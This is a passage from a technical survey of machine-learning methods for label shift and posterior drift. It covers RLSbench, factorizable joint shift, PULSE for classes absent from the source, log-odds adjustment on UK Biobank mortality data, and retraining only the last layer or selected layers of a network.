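3. After the pass, estimate new weights with the soft version of BBSE, allowing only non-negative weights that imply class shares summing to one.
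4. Average the new weights with the old ones and continue.

The procedure is circular because the estimated weights are reliable only if generalized label shift holds, and the weights are supposed to bring it about. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the representations match under some set of weights, the procedure returns those weights, even if they are wrong. If the network in the example matched the unweighted distributions completely during the first pass, it would predict "positive" for half of the target inputs, and the estimated weights would stay at 1.

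A perfect match under the correct weights also doesn't guarantee that the classes line up. In Zhao's example with one numerical input, the correct weights are 1 and the distributions match, but the classes are swapped. Tachet des Combes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each class occupies its own region of the representation space and that this region is the same in both domains. Unlabelled data can't confirm that the regions are the same.

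Their experiments used two collections of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), two collections of pictures of everyday objects, and VisDA, whose source images are computer-generated. To make class shares differ more, they also removed 70% of the source examples from half of the classes. The table gives target accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Digits | Digits, reduced source | VisDA | VisDA, reduced source |
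|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| DANN | 93.2 | 83.2 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| DANN with estimated weights | 94.9 | 92.5 | 63.5 | 60.2 |
| DANN with true weights | 95.3 | 94.5 | 64.2 | 62.1 |

Weighting adds less than 2 points with the original data but recovers most of what DANN loses with the reduced source. On 100 further digit tasks with different subsets of the classes, weighted DANN beat plain DANN every time, by 6.6 points on average, and its advantage grew with the distance between the label distributions. Weighted CDAN beat plain CDAN on 94 of the 100 tasks, but by only 2.3 points on average.

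Nearly all of the gain comes from weighting the alignment. When the researchers used the true weights on digits with a reduced source, weighting only the alignment raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%. Each accuracy is the best the method reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. Reporting peak accuracy favours plain DANN, whose accuracy declines later, but it overstates how well every method would perform in deployment.

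### RLSbench

Garg and colleagues built RLSbench to compare adaptation methods under stricter and more uniform conditions. They study "relaxed label shift", in which the class shares may change in any way but the appearance of each class changes only a little. Some distance between p(x|y) and q(x|y) must stay below a small limit for every class. They concede that this condition is hard to verify with finite data, so they rely on changes that occur in existing data sets.

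The benchmark combines 14 data sets, which provide 56 pairs of source and target domains. Most of the data sets contain images, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects, satellite images from different regions and years, and tissue samples from different hospitals. Others contain online comments to screen for toxicity, census records for predicting income, and hospital records for predicting readmission.

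The source and target have similar class shares in most of these pairs, so the researchers resampled the target data. They drew new shares from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones, with a parameter that ranged from 10 for mild shifts to 0.5 for severe ones. They left the source data unchanged because a team can often choose its training data but not the cases its model will later have to handle. Including the versions with the original shares, this produced 560 pairs, and the researchers trained more than 30,000 models on them.

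The study tested 13 methods, including alignment methods such as DANN, test-time methods such as TENT, and self-training methods, which train the model on its own predictions for target inputs as if they were labels. It did not use target labels to choose any method's settings or decide when to stop training. On the tabular data, the choice of stopping rule changed accuracy by about 8 points, so a comparison that uses target labels to decide when to stop can be badly misleading.

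When the class shares changed little or not at all, most methods improved on a model trained only on source data. Under the most severe shifts, all the popular methods except Noisy Student, a self-training method, performed worse than that model. Earlier work had shown this weakness in methods like DANN, and Garg and colleagues also found it in self-training and test-time methods.

Their remedy has two steps and works with almost any of these methods:

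1. Before each pass through the data, draw equal numbers of source examples from every class. Label the target inputs with the current model and draw equal numbers from every predicted class. Then run the adaptation method on these balanced samples.
2. After training, estimate q(y) and apply prior correction to the model's outputs. The training data were balanced, so the class weights are proportional to the estimated target shares.

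The first step removes the difference in class shares that makes matching harmful, and the second restores the true shares. How well the balancing works depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose 90% of 1,000 target inputs are positive and the model labels 95% of each class correctly. It predicts "positive" for 860 inputs and "negative" for 140, but 45 of the 140 are actually positive. Drawing equally from the two predicted groups gives a sample that is 66% positive. If the model labels only 80% of each class correctly, the sample is 83% positive.

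Balancing and prior correction often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class shares shifted a lot. The effect was below half a point when the shares did not change. Balancing helped nearly every method when the shift was large. Prior correction slightly reduced the accuracy of Noisy Student and the test-time methods under small shifts but improved it under larger ones.

No method was best everywhere. With both steps, a self-training method called FixMatch did best on images overall, and CDAN did best on tabular data. Under the most extreme shifts in the image data, the test-time methods, which need little compute, often beat all the others. On text, the plain source model with prior correction did best, so adapting to changed appearance brought no further benefit.

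The weighted versions of DANN and CDAN again did better than the unweighted ones, but under severe shifts they often did worse than the source model. In the earlier experiments, weighted DANN had clearly beaten the source model. The results probably differ partly because Garg and colleagues trained stronger source models, using varied versions of each image, and did not use target labels to decide when to stop training.

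In *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture*, Fan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) instead weight the source examples to have the target's class shares, then pool them with the target examples for training. Without the weighting, the pool's class shares would lie between p(y) and q(y). Their theory assumes that p(x|y) stays fixed, so it does not cover the changes in appearance in RLSbench.

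The second step of the RLSbench remedy relies on estimators such as RLLS and maximum likelihood. Their guarantees no longer apply when p(x|y) changes, but they were still useful. On images and tabular data, they were more accurate with adapted models than with source models, which suggests that adaptation had made each class more similar across domains. But Garg and colleagues found that the estimators' success depended on how the appearance of the classes had changed, and that the corrected models still fell short of the best achievable results. The changes in class shares were also artificial, so the gains in a real deployment could be larger or smaller.

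### Factorizable joint shift

Relaxed label shift limits how much a class may change. Factorizable joint shift instead limits the form of the change. It requires

q(x, y) = a(x) b(y) p(x, y)

for some function a of the input and some function b of the class. Label shift is the case in which a(x) is always 1, and covariate shift is the case in which b(y) is always 1. Any combination of the two, in either order, also has this form, as when an outbreak coincides with a new referral policy.

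For a given input, a(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the class probabilities. Adapting these probabilities requires only prior correction, with b(y) in place of the class weight. The class weight is not generally equal to b(y), because it is b(y) times the average of a(x) over the source inputs of class y. If the clinic now sees older patients, and older patients are ill more often, part of the rise in prevalence comes from a(x), and correcting with the full class weights would count age twice.

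The researchers who proposed this kind of shift claimed that unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate it completely. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) showed that this requires further assumptions, because for any choice of b(y), a suitable a(x) reproduces the target inputs exactly. For example, in the clinic where coughing is the only input, the share of coughing patients has risen from 10.8% to 18%, and each row of the table explains the rise equally well.

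| b(pneumonia) / b(no pneumonia) | Patients with pneumonia | Probability of pneumonia given a cough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 21% |
| 11 (label shift) | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 24% | 90% |

A survey of how common pneumonia is among the clinic's patients would narrow this range, because each value in the second column belongs to only one row. Data from more unlabelled patients would not. Tasche (2026) notes that with two classes, the target inputs and the class shares together always determine a single solution. For the general case, he gives a procedure that adjusts a and b in turn, but he does not prove that it converges. Labelled target examples are also more useful here than under arbitrary change, because with k classes only k − 1 ratios between the values of b are unknown, however complicated a(x) may be.

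Without surveys or labels, a team has to make assumptions about the shift. Tasche considers the assumption that a(x) averages 1 within every class, which makes b(y) equal to the class weight. This would hold, for instance, if the clinic began to see more women during an outbreak that affected both sexes equally. Each class would then contain a larger share of women than before, so ordinary label shift would not hold. Expectation-maximisation can still find the right class shares, and prior correction gives the right probabilities. The label shift methods therefore work under somewhat weaker conditions than their usual derivation requires.

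This example is also a case of generalized label shift, since a representation that ignores sex has the same distribution within each class as before. Tasche proves that generalized label shift implies factorizable joint shift if the representation keeps all the information about the label in both domains. The class weights are then the right correction for the original model, and they can be used without finding the representation. The proof assumes that every target input could also have occurred in the source, so it does not apply to a model trained on computer-generated images and then applied to photographs.

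Numerical outputs are harder. Tasche extends expectation-maximisation to them and proves that no step moves the implied distribution of the inputs further from the observed one. He tries the method on a small example with a normally distributed output and a single yes-or-no input. From three different starting guesses, it reproduced the target share of "yes" inputs (40%) almost exactly but gave clearly different output distributions. The input contains so little information that the answer depends on the starting guess, and there is no basis in the data for preferring one guess over another.

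### Classes absent from the source

A new disease breaks the methods above in another way, because the model has no output for it. Prior correction can only redistribute probability among the known classes, and BBSE attributes the new cases to whichever known classes they resemble. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study the case in which the known classes change only in frequency while one new class appears. The target inputs then follow

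q(x) = Σ_y q(y) p(x|y) + q(new) q(x|new)

where the sum runs over the known classes. Both q(new) and q(x|new) are unknown, so the share of the new class depends on what it may look like. Suppose a clinic has only ever recorded healthy people, 5% of whom have a fever, and now 24% of its visitors do. If the new disease always causes a fever, the 76% without one are all healthy. They represent 95% of the healthy visitors, so 80% of all visitors are healthy and 20% have the disease. But if only half of those with the disease have a fever, the same data imply that 42% have it.

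Garg and colleagues prove that at least one region of the input space must be free of the new class, and that the known classes must be distinguishable within it. This is necessary but not sufficient, because two different regions can meet the requirement and imply different class shares. They give two conditions that are each sufficient:

- **Strong positivity:** each known class has some inputs that no other class produces, including the new one.
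- **Separability:** the new class never produces inputs that a known class could produce, and the known classes are distinguishable from one another.

Both conditions concern a class with no labelled examples, so a team has to justify them from knowledge of the subject. A new disease with a distinctive pattern on a scan might satisfy them, while one that often causes no symptoms would overlap with "healthy".

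Under strong positivity, a team can estimate the share of each known class separately. Suppose 40% of a class's source examples receive a probability above 0.99 for that class, and no other inputs do. If 10% of the target inputs receive such a probability, the class must make up 25% of the target. Subtracting the estimated shares of all known classes from 100% gives the share of the new class, but the errors in those estimates add up. With 100 known classes, overestimating each by 0.3 percentage points makes the new class appear 30 points too small.

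PULSE, the method Garg and colleagues propose, avoids this subtraction. It uses the separate estimates only for the relative proportions of the known classes, and resamples the source data to match them. The target is then a mixture of two groups, the resampled source and the new class. PULSE estimates the size of the new class and trains a second model to recognise it. During training, it repeatedly leaves out the target inputs that look most like known classes, so that the model does not learn to classify them as new. The final classifier multiplies the second model's probability that an input belongs to a known class by the original model's prior-corrected probabilities.

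The researchers tested PULSE on seven data sets, pooling some randomly chosen classes in each into a single new one. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the error in the new class's share in percentage points. DermNet contains photographs of skin diseases. BODA is an earlier method for data with new classes. The domain classifier learns to distinguish source from target inputs but does not allow for changes among the known classes.

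| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | DermNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 67.1 | 46.6 | 41.4 |
| BODA | 63.1 (16.2) | 36.1 (41.0) | 43.8 (20.7) |
| Domain classifier | 47.4 (33.1) | 45.8 (4.6) | 40.6 (8.3) |
| Separate estimate for each class | 83.6 (3.6) | 36.3 (29.8) | 46.0 (31.3) |
| PULSE | 86.1 (0.8) | 63.4 (7.8) | 48.9 (4.3) |

PULSE had the highest accuracy on all seven data sets, though on CIFAR-100 the domain classifier estimated the new class's share more precisely. Separate estimates work well on CIFAR-10 but badly on CIFAR-100, which has many more classes, as expected if their errors accumulate. The comparison probably overstates PULSE's advantage somewhat, because the earlier methods ran with their default settings. Those methods improved when the researchers changed the thresholds for calling an input new or removed the terms that align source and target.

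PULSE also needs a classifier whose most confident predictions for each class are almost always right. These experiments were designed so that the known classes looked the same in both domains. If a known disease started to look different on scans, the method could mistake some of its cases for a new disease.

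## When the labelling rule changes

The methods described so far rely on unlabelled target inputs, which contain no information about a new labelling rule if the inputs have not changed. When the clinic starts filing bronchitis under the same heading as pneumonia, a model can learn the new rule only from cases that someone has labelled under it.

A team could ignore the old rule and train only on m labelled target examples, but the excess risk then falls slowly as m grows. Cai and Wei note that it shrinks at best in proportion to m^(−s(1+b)/(2s+d)), where s describes how smoothly the new rule varies with the input. As in the rates for label shift, d is the number of input features and b is larger when fewer inputs are ambiguous. With ten features and s = b = 1, halving the excess risk takes 64 times as many labels.

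Assuming a link between the old and new labelling rules reduces the number of target labels needed, because the source data then determine most of the new rule and target labels are needed only for the rest. A stricter assumption leaves less to learn from the target labels, but is more likely to be wrong.

### Rules that favour the same class

Let p(1|x) and q(1|x) be the probabilities that input x belongs to class 1 under the old and the new rule. Cai and Wei assume that, for every input,

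(p(1|x) − ½)(q(1|x) − ½) ≥ 0

|p(1|x) − ½| ≥ C |q(1|x) − ½|^γ

The first condition means that both rules favour the same class. This is plausible when crowd workers label the source and experts label the target, because even careless workers are usually right more than half the time. The second condition sets a minimum for how clearly the old rule favours that class. C is a positive constant, and γ is the relative signal exponent. If γ is small, the old labels are informative even where the new ones are nearly random.

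With n labelled source examples and m labelled target examples, the excess risk of the best method in the worst case shrinks in proportion to

(n^((2s+d)/(2γs+d)) + m)^(−s(1+b)/(2s+d))

This is the rate for target data alone, but with a larger sample. Cai and Wei therefore call the first term in the brackets the effective sample size of the source data. The table shows this size for 10,000 source examples with four features and s = 1, ignoring constants. The second column gives the lowest possible probability under the old rule when the probability under the new rule is 60% and C = 1.

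| γ | Old probability when the new one is 60% | Target examples that 10,000 source examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 63,000 |
| 1 | 60% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 51% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 50.01% | 100 |

When γ is below 1, a source example is worth more than a target example. This might happen if experts labelled the source and crowd workers labelled the target. As γ approaches zero, the value of the 10,000 source examples approaches that of a million target examples. As γ grows, their value falls towards that of a single target example, however many source examples there are.

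The formula also allows m = 0, so a model can approach the lowest possible error rate without any target labels. Adapting to posterior drift generally requires such labels, but they are unnecessary here because the source and target rules are assumed to agree on the most likely class for every input. The best classifier for the source is then also the best one for the target. Unlabelled inputs cannot confirm this assumption.

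The assumption also guarantees only that the likelier class stays the same. At the clinic, the new filing rule raises the share of coughing patients with the label from 8.3% to 30%. Both figures are below 50%, so a classifier that predicts the likelier class needs no change. But doctors who treat everyone whose probability is at least 20% should now treat coughing patients, and they won't if they rely on the old model's estimate of 8.3%.

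Cai and Wei reach the optimal rate with a nearest-neighbour method. It classifies an input by a vote among similar examples from both data sets, with a different weight for each set. The best weights depend on γ and s, which a team seldom knows, so a second version adds neighbours one at a time until the vote is decisive. If the two data sets favour different labels, it chooses the label with the stronger evidence. The second version's rate is worse by only a logarithmic factor.

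An experiment on satellite data classified land as farm or forest, using 50 expert labels and between 25 and 800 crowdsourced ones. The method consistently beat one that pooled the labels without distinguishing their origin, most clearly with 100 to 400 crowdsourced labels. The test set had only 166 examples.

Cai and Wei derive their rate without assuming anything about how smooth the old rule is. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, show that a smooth old rule makes the source data more useful. With four features, no target labels, γ = 1, b = 0 and a rather rough new rule (s = 0.5), halving the excess risk takes about 1,000 times as many source examples under Cai and Wei's rate, but 64 times as many if the old rule has a smoothness of 1.

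### Rules that favour different classes

The first condition fails when a rule change moves some inputs from one class to the other. In *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data* (2023), Fan, Gao and Klusowski object that links like Cai and Wei's are specific and often untestable. Their classifier first estimates q(1|x) from the target labels. If the estimate is far enough from ½, it determines the prediction. Otherwise the target data are inconclusive, and the prediction comes from a classifier trained on the source data.

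Suppose the two rules' probabilities never differ by more than Δ. Fan and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best achievable excess risk is then proportional to the smaller of

n^(−s(1+b)/(2s+d)) + Δ^(1+b) and m^(−s(1+b)/(2s+d))

The second expression is the result from target labels alone, so an unreliable source does little harm. More source data does not remove the term Δ^(1+b), so the source can help only if Δ is below about m^(−s/(2s+d)). With four features and s = 1, this limit is 0.32 for 1,000 target labels and 0.1 for a million. A roughly correct old rule therefore stops being useful as target labels accumulate.

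Some rule changes are simpler. In a common model of label noise, which Fan and colleagues also discuss, source annotators flip each true label with a fixed probability that depends only on the class. If they mislabel 10% of negatives and 20% of positives, then p(1|x) = 0.1 + 0.7 q(1|x). An input with an even chance of being positive under the correct rule has a source probability of 45%, so a team needs only the two flip rates to work out that the decision threshold should move from 50% to 45%.

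Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, relate the source and target through the boundary between the classes instead of the probabilities. They assume that the new boundary is approximately the old one after a simple transformation, such as a shift or a rotation. If a hospital lowers the blood sugar level at which it diagnoses diabetes, for example, only the size of the shift is unknown. Their method learns the old boundary from source data, then picks the transformation that makes the fewest errors on half of the target labels.

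They use the other half to choose between this classifier, the unchanged source classifier and one trained only on target data. This comparison guards against negative transfer, in which source data make the result worse, but it cannot reliably detect small differences between the classifiers. With 100 labels set aside, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

### A linear adjustment to the log-odds

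Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, also allow the likelier class to change. They assume that

log [q(1|x)/q(0|x)] = log [p(1|x)/p(0|x)] + β·T(x)

where T(x) is a short list of features that the team chooses and β contains one unknown coefficient for each. The team trains a model on the source data, computes its log-odds for every labelled target example, and fits β by logistic regression with those log-odds held fixed. The source model can be of any kind that gives probabilities.

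The clinic's new filing rule has this form if T(x) is 1 for patients who cough and 0 for the rest. A single coefficient, β = 1.55, then raises the figure for coughing patients from 8.3% to 30% and leaves the figure for the others unchanged.

If T(x) is always 1, the adjustment adds the same constant to everyone's log-odds, just as prior correction does for label shift with two classes. Under label shift, we can estimate this constant from unlabelled inputs, but we need labels if p(x) has stayed the same and doctors have simply become more lenient.

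Choosing the wrong features makes the model's probabilities wrong. If the clinic's staff fit only a constant after the change in filing, then even with unlimited labels the model would give coughing patients a probability of about 27% instead of 30%. It would give patients without a cough about 0.46%, four times the correct figure.

Maity and colleagues prove that the best possible excess risk is proportional to

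(n^(−s/(2s+d)) + √(j/m))^(1+b)

apart from a logarithmic factor, where j is the number of chosen features and s now describes the smoothness of the old rule. The first term is the error in learning the old rule from source data, and the second is the error in learning the adjustment from target data. With four features and s = 1, a million source examples bring the first term down to 0.1. The second reaches that level with 100 target labels per coefficient. *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* (2025) derives a similar two-part split for links of a more general form.

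The second term remains even if β is zero and the rule has not changed. To explain why, Maity and colleagues consider a source in which each input is equally likely to belong to either class, with only a constant to learn. Every target label is then a toss of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. The best prediction is the more likely side, which only target labels can reveal. Estimating the bias from m tosses gives an error proportional to 1/√m. More source data cannot reduce this error, because source labels are tosses of a different coin.

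If the coin favours class 1 by 55% to 45%, a majority vote over 100 labels picks the wrong class in about 16% of samples. Each such mistake raises the error rate by 10 percentage points. Even if the coin is fair, a team cannot know this without tossing it. Cai and Wei avoid this problem only because they assume in advance that the more likely class is the same in both domains.

In simulations by Maity and colleagues with 2,000 source and 100 target examples, the adjusted model was clearly more accurate than the source model when the source and target labelling rules differed a lot. When the rules hardly differed, the source model was slightly more accurate, because fitting an unnecessary correction adds noise.

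Cai and Pu (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, find the same pattern for numerical outputs. They assume that the new rule equals the old one plus a polynomial, up to an average error of ε. Source data improve the estimate only if ε is below about m^(−s/(2s+d)), the same limit as for Δ above, and the source is larger or its rule smoother. Even when ε is zero, the squared error contains a term proportional to 1/m, which comes from learning the polynomial.

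### Predicting mortality in a smaller group

Maity and colleagues applied their adjustment to the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They predicted whether participants would die within ten years of their first visit, using 34 features such as age and health. The source group was 233,810 participants who described themselves as White, and the target group was 10,699 who described themselves as Asian. The link allows the two groups to have different feature distributions, as long as the source covers the range found in the target.

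In a logistic regression, they kept the source coefficients for all 561 pairs of features and refitted only the 34 coefficients for single features, because they expected the groups to differ more in the effects of single features than in how features combine. For a random forest, they added a linear function of the features to its log-odds. The table gives results for Asian participants. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

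| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, source only | 68.0% | 77.5% | 72.8% | 0.769 |
| Logistic, target only | 64.0% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 0.751 |
| Logistic, adjusted | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 0.773 |
| Forest, source only | 50.0% | 84.2% | 67.1% | 0.814 |
| Forest, target only | 48.0% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 0.805 |
| Forest, adjusted | 82.0% | 70.1% | 76.1% | 0.814 |

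The adjusted models had the highest balanced accuracy, and training on the target alone did worst. But the adjusted models' AUC was hardly higher than the source models'. The adjustment mainly made the models predict death more often, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Lowering the source models' decision threshold might have achieved much of the same gain. The sensitivities are uncertain because only about 250 people in the whole target group died.

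### A new output layer on a shared representation

The third kind of link assumes that the old and new rules depend on the same representation Φ(x) and differ only in the output layer. A hospital might have trained one network to predict many conditions from X-rays, with a separate output layer for each. For a new condition, or a new definition of an old one, the hospital would then need to train only a new output layer.

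Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse this with T source tasks, each with n labelled examples. The correct output in task t is wₜ·Φ(x) plus random noise. The method has two steps:

1. Fit one representation and T output layers jointly to all nT source examples.
2. Freeze the representation and fit a new output layer to the m target examples.

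If Φ is a linear map from d input features to k new ones, the excess squared error is at most proportional to

dk/(nT) + k/m

compared with d/m for training on the target alone. Suppose there are 10,000 input features and the representation has 50. The second term then reaches 0.1 with 500 target labels, whereas training without the source tasks would take 100,000. Bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes 5 million source examples, but they can be spread over all the tasks.

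Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the analysis to classification and to non-linear output layers. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the excess risk is

(1/ν) √((C(Φ) + T·C(w)) / (nT)) + √(C(w)/m)

Here C(Φ) and C(w) measure the complexity of the representation and of one output layer, roughly by their number of parameters. When source data are abundant, the number of target labels needed for a given error depends only on C(w) and is still proportional to the size of the output layer. Halving the part of the error bound that depends on the number of target labels takes four times as many labels, compared with twice as many in the bound by Du and colleagues.

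Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that p(x) is the same for every task, so their setting is strict posterior drift with several sources. Du and colleagues allow p(x) to differ between tasks, as long as the source inputs vary in every direction that the target inputs do.

Both results require diverse source tasks. Du and colleagues require the vectors w₁, …, w_T to cover all k directions of the representation about equally. Formally, if these vectors are the columns of a matrix, the square of its k-th largest singular value must be at least proportional to T/k, so there must be at least k source tasks. In the bound by Tripuraneni and colleagues, ν measures diversity. If ν is ten times smaller, keeping the first term the same takes 100 times as many source examples.

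The condition fails when the new rule needs a feature that no source task uses. Suppose all the hospital's source tasks depend only on cloudy areas in the lungs. The network can then learn these tasks without representing the size of the heart. If the new task is to detect an enlarged heart, a new output layer cannot recover the missing information, however many labels the hospital collects.

More examples of the same tasks would not help either. Du and colleagues cite an earlier result for T source tasks drawn at random from a population of tasks. Without assuming further structure, an error proportional to 1/T can remain no matter how many examples each task has.

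This limits what the theory can guarantee for an ordinary deployed model, which usually has only one source task. A ten-class classifier has ten output vectors, which cannot cover 512 directions. Its representation may still contain the information needed for a new labelling rule, but these theorems do not prove that it does. The next section covers experiments on retraining the output layer, which are better evidence on this question.

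### Renamed classes

The value of a link between old and new labels is easiest to see when only the class names change. Suppose a classifier separates ten classes perfectly, and a new database gives the same classes different names. The model only has to learn which new name belongs to which old one. There are about 3.6 million possible assignments, but nine labelled cases are enough if the team picks one from each of nine predicted classes, because the tenth name follows by elimination. If the classes are equally common and the team picks cases at random, it needs about 19 on average.

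An unrestricted output layer has 512 weights and one constant for each class, or 5,130 parameters. The theory above suggests that learning such a layer from scratch takes thousands of labels, even though the correct new layer is only the old one with its classes reordered.

| Assumed link | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| The classes have new names | One assignment of ten names |
| Each class's logit changes by a constant | 9 |
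| The new logits are linear functions of the ten old ones | 110 |
| The output layer may change in any way | 5,130 |

An imperfect model needs a few more labels. If 90% of the cases in each predicted class belong to it, a single label for each of nine classes gives a completely correct assignment only 39% of the time. Taking a majority vote over five labels per class raises this to over 90%.

The team can also use extra labels to test the link itself. Suppose the new database has split one old class into two equally common ones, which no renaming can represent. If the team checks five cases from that class, there is a 94% chance that both new names appear. If the model is accurate, finding different new names within one predicted class means that the team needs a less restrictive link and more labels.

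## Retraining the output layer on a fixed representation

The theory in the previous section gives how many labels a new output layer needs if the representation contains the right information. It cannot guarantee that a network trained on a single source task has such a representation. Experiments can test this by freezing the representation, fitting a new output layer to labelled target examples and measuring the resulting accuracy.

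### The procedure

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use a simple version of this method:

1. Run each labelled target example through the frozen network once and store its representation Φ(x).
2. Discard the old output layer and fit a new one, w, by minimising Σᵢ ℓ(w(Φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ‖w‖₁, where ℓ is the usual classification loss and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.
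3. Choose λ by fitting on half of the examples and testing on the other half, then refit on all of them.

The second term in the formula is a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It matters because the representation often has more entries than there are examples. In one experiment with bird pictures, each vector had 2,048 entries and there were only about 500 examples, so a layer trained without the penalty could fit accidental patterns. The penalty raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 87.7% to 92.9%. Fitting the layer is ordinary logistic regression, which takes minutes on one graphics processor even with 1.2 million stored vectors.

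A new output layer cannot recover information that the representation lacks, such as the size of the heart in the earlier example. The clinic's network may lack the information needed to apply the new filing rule, because bronchitis patients and healthy people had the same label in the source data and training did not require the network to distinguish them.

### Which layer has to change

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this question for all parts of a network in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on new data. Surgical fine-tuning changes only one block of neighbouring layers, such as the output layer, and freezes the rest.

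Their theory concerns a network with two layers and a numerical output,

f(x) = v · φ(Bx)

where the matrix B is the first layer, the vector v is the output layer, and φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They assume that the network makes no errors in the source domain and prove two propositions.

The first covers distorted inputs, where each target input is Ax instead of x, for some invertible matrix A, and the correct output stays the same. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the distortion and brings the target error to zero, whereas changing v may not be enough. In the counterexample, A reverses the sign of every input. If all entries of Bx were positive in the source domain, they are all negative in the target domain, and ReLU turns them into zeros. The output layer then gives the same output for every input, whatever the value of v.

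In the second proposition, the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by a number t. Replacing the output weights v with tv brings the error to zero, whereas changing the first layer B may not be enough. In the counterexample, t = −1 makes the correct outputs negative, and the output weights are all positive. Since ReLU never produces a negative number, the weighted sum can't be negative, whatever the first layer does.

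This second result depends on the change of sign. If t is positive, replacing B with tB works as well as changing v, because ReLU passes a positive factor through unchanged. For example, if all outputs double, doubling B works as well as fitting a new output layer.

Lee and colleagues also prove that tuning one layer can beat tuning both. In their example, half of the target inputs vary in directions that never occurred in the source domain, and few labelled target examples are available. Tuning only the first layer learns the new directions and leaves everything else intact. Tuning both layers also changes the output layer v, which worsens predictions for inputs that resemble the source data but aren't covered by the target examples. The labelling rule is the same in both domains, so the theorem supports freezing the output layer when inputs change. They don't prove a corresponding result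 for freezing the representation when outputs change, so the support for doing that is experimental.

### Experiments with single blocks

Lee and colleagues compared the blocks on seven image tasks, which they sorted into three kinds. In the first, the target images are blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. In the second, the classes stay the same but contain new subtypes, such as different vegetables. The third, which they call output-level shift, includes CIFAR-Flip, in which the ten classes of CIFAR-10 swap labels in pairs, so that label y becomes 9 − y. For example, the label for airplane pictures changes from 0 to 9, which used to mean "truck".

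They call such a change in the link between features and labels "label shift", which differs from the usual definition. All ten classes are equally common before and after the swap, so p(y) stays the same. The swap changes p(y|x), so CIFAR-Flip is a case of posterior drift.

The table gives target accuracies in per cent. The last column names the block that worked best.

| Task | No adaptation | All layers tuned | Best single block | Which block |
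|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
| Living-17 (new subtypes) | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes) | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Output layer |
| Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Output layer |
| CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Output layer |

The result is clearest for CIFAR-Flip, where tuning every layer leaves an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 6.2% after retraining only the output layer. The right solution is the old output layer with its classes in reverse order, so changing the other layers can only move the network away from it. This rule change is unusually easy because the new classes are the old ones under other names.

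The 1.9-point difference on Waterbirds is only slightly larger than the standard errors of the two results. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are probably accuracies on the hardest group, although Lee and colleagues describe them as averages. Both tasks have two classes, and their target samples contain equal numbers from every group, so an average accuracy of about 30% would be worse than guessing.

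They picked the best block by trying each one and comparing the results on further labelled target data. They also tested two ways to choose automatically. The better method gives a layer a higher learning rate if its gradient is large relative to its parameters. It reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-Flip, but did no better than tuning everything on Waterbirds and CelebA. The other method freezes layers whose gradients vary a lot between inputs, and it reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip. A team that knows from its records that only the labelling rule has changed would do better to choose the output layer by hand.

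In another experiment, Lee and colleagues damaged one block of a CIFAR-10 network by adding random noise to its parameters. They then tuned either a single block or all of them together. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Noise added to | First block tuned | Second block tuned | Third block tuned | Output layer tuned | All tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 33.7 | 87.8 |
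| Second block | 27.7 | 92.6 | 59.7 | 34.8 | 91.9 |
| Third block | 27.2 | 46.6 | 92.1 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Output layer | 37.4 | 61.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.3 |

Retraining the output layer works only if the output layer is what was damaged. When the first block is damaged instead, retraining the output layer reaches 33.7% accuracy, because the later layers receive scrambled features and much of the information about the class is lost before the output layer. However, tuning the third block repairs a damaged output layer as well as tuning the output layer does, so restoring accuracy by tuning a block does not by itself prove that the shift was located there.

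### Spurious correlations

Waterbirds and CelebA are datasets used to test whether a model relies on a feature that correlates with the class but does not define it. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair in portraits, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. A network can do well on such data by using the background or the person's sex, but it then fails on exceptions such as waterbirds on land or blond men.

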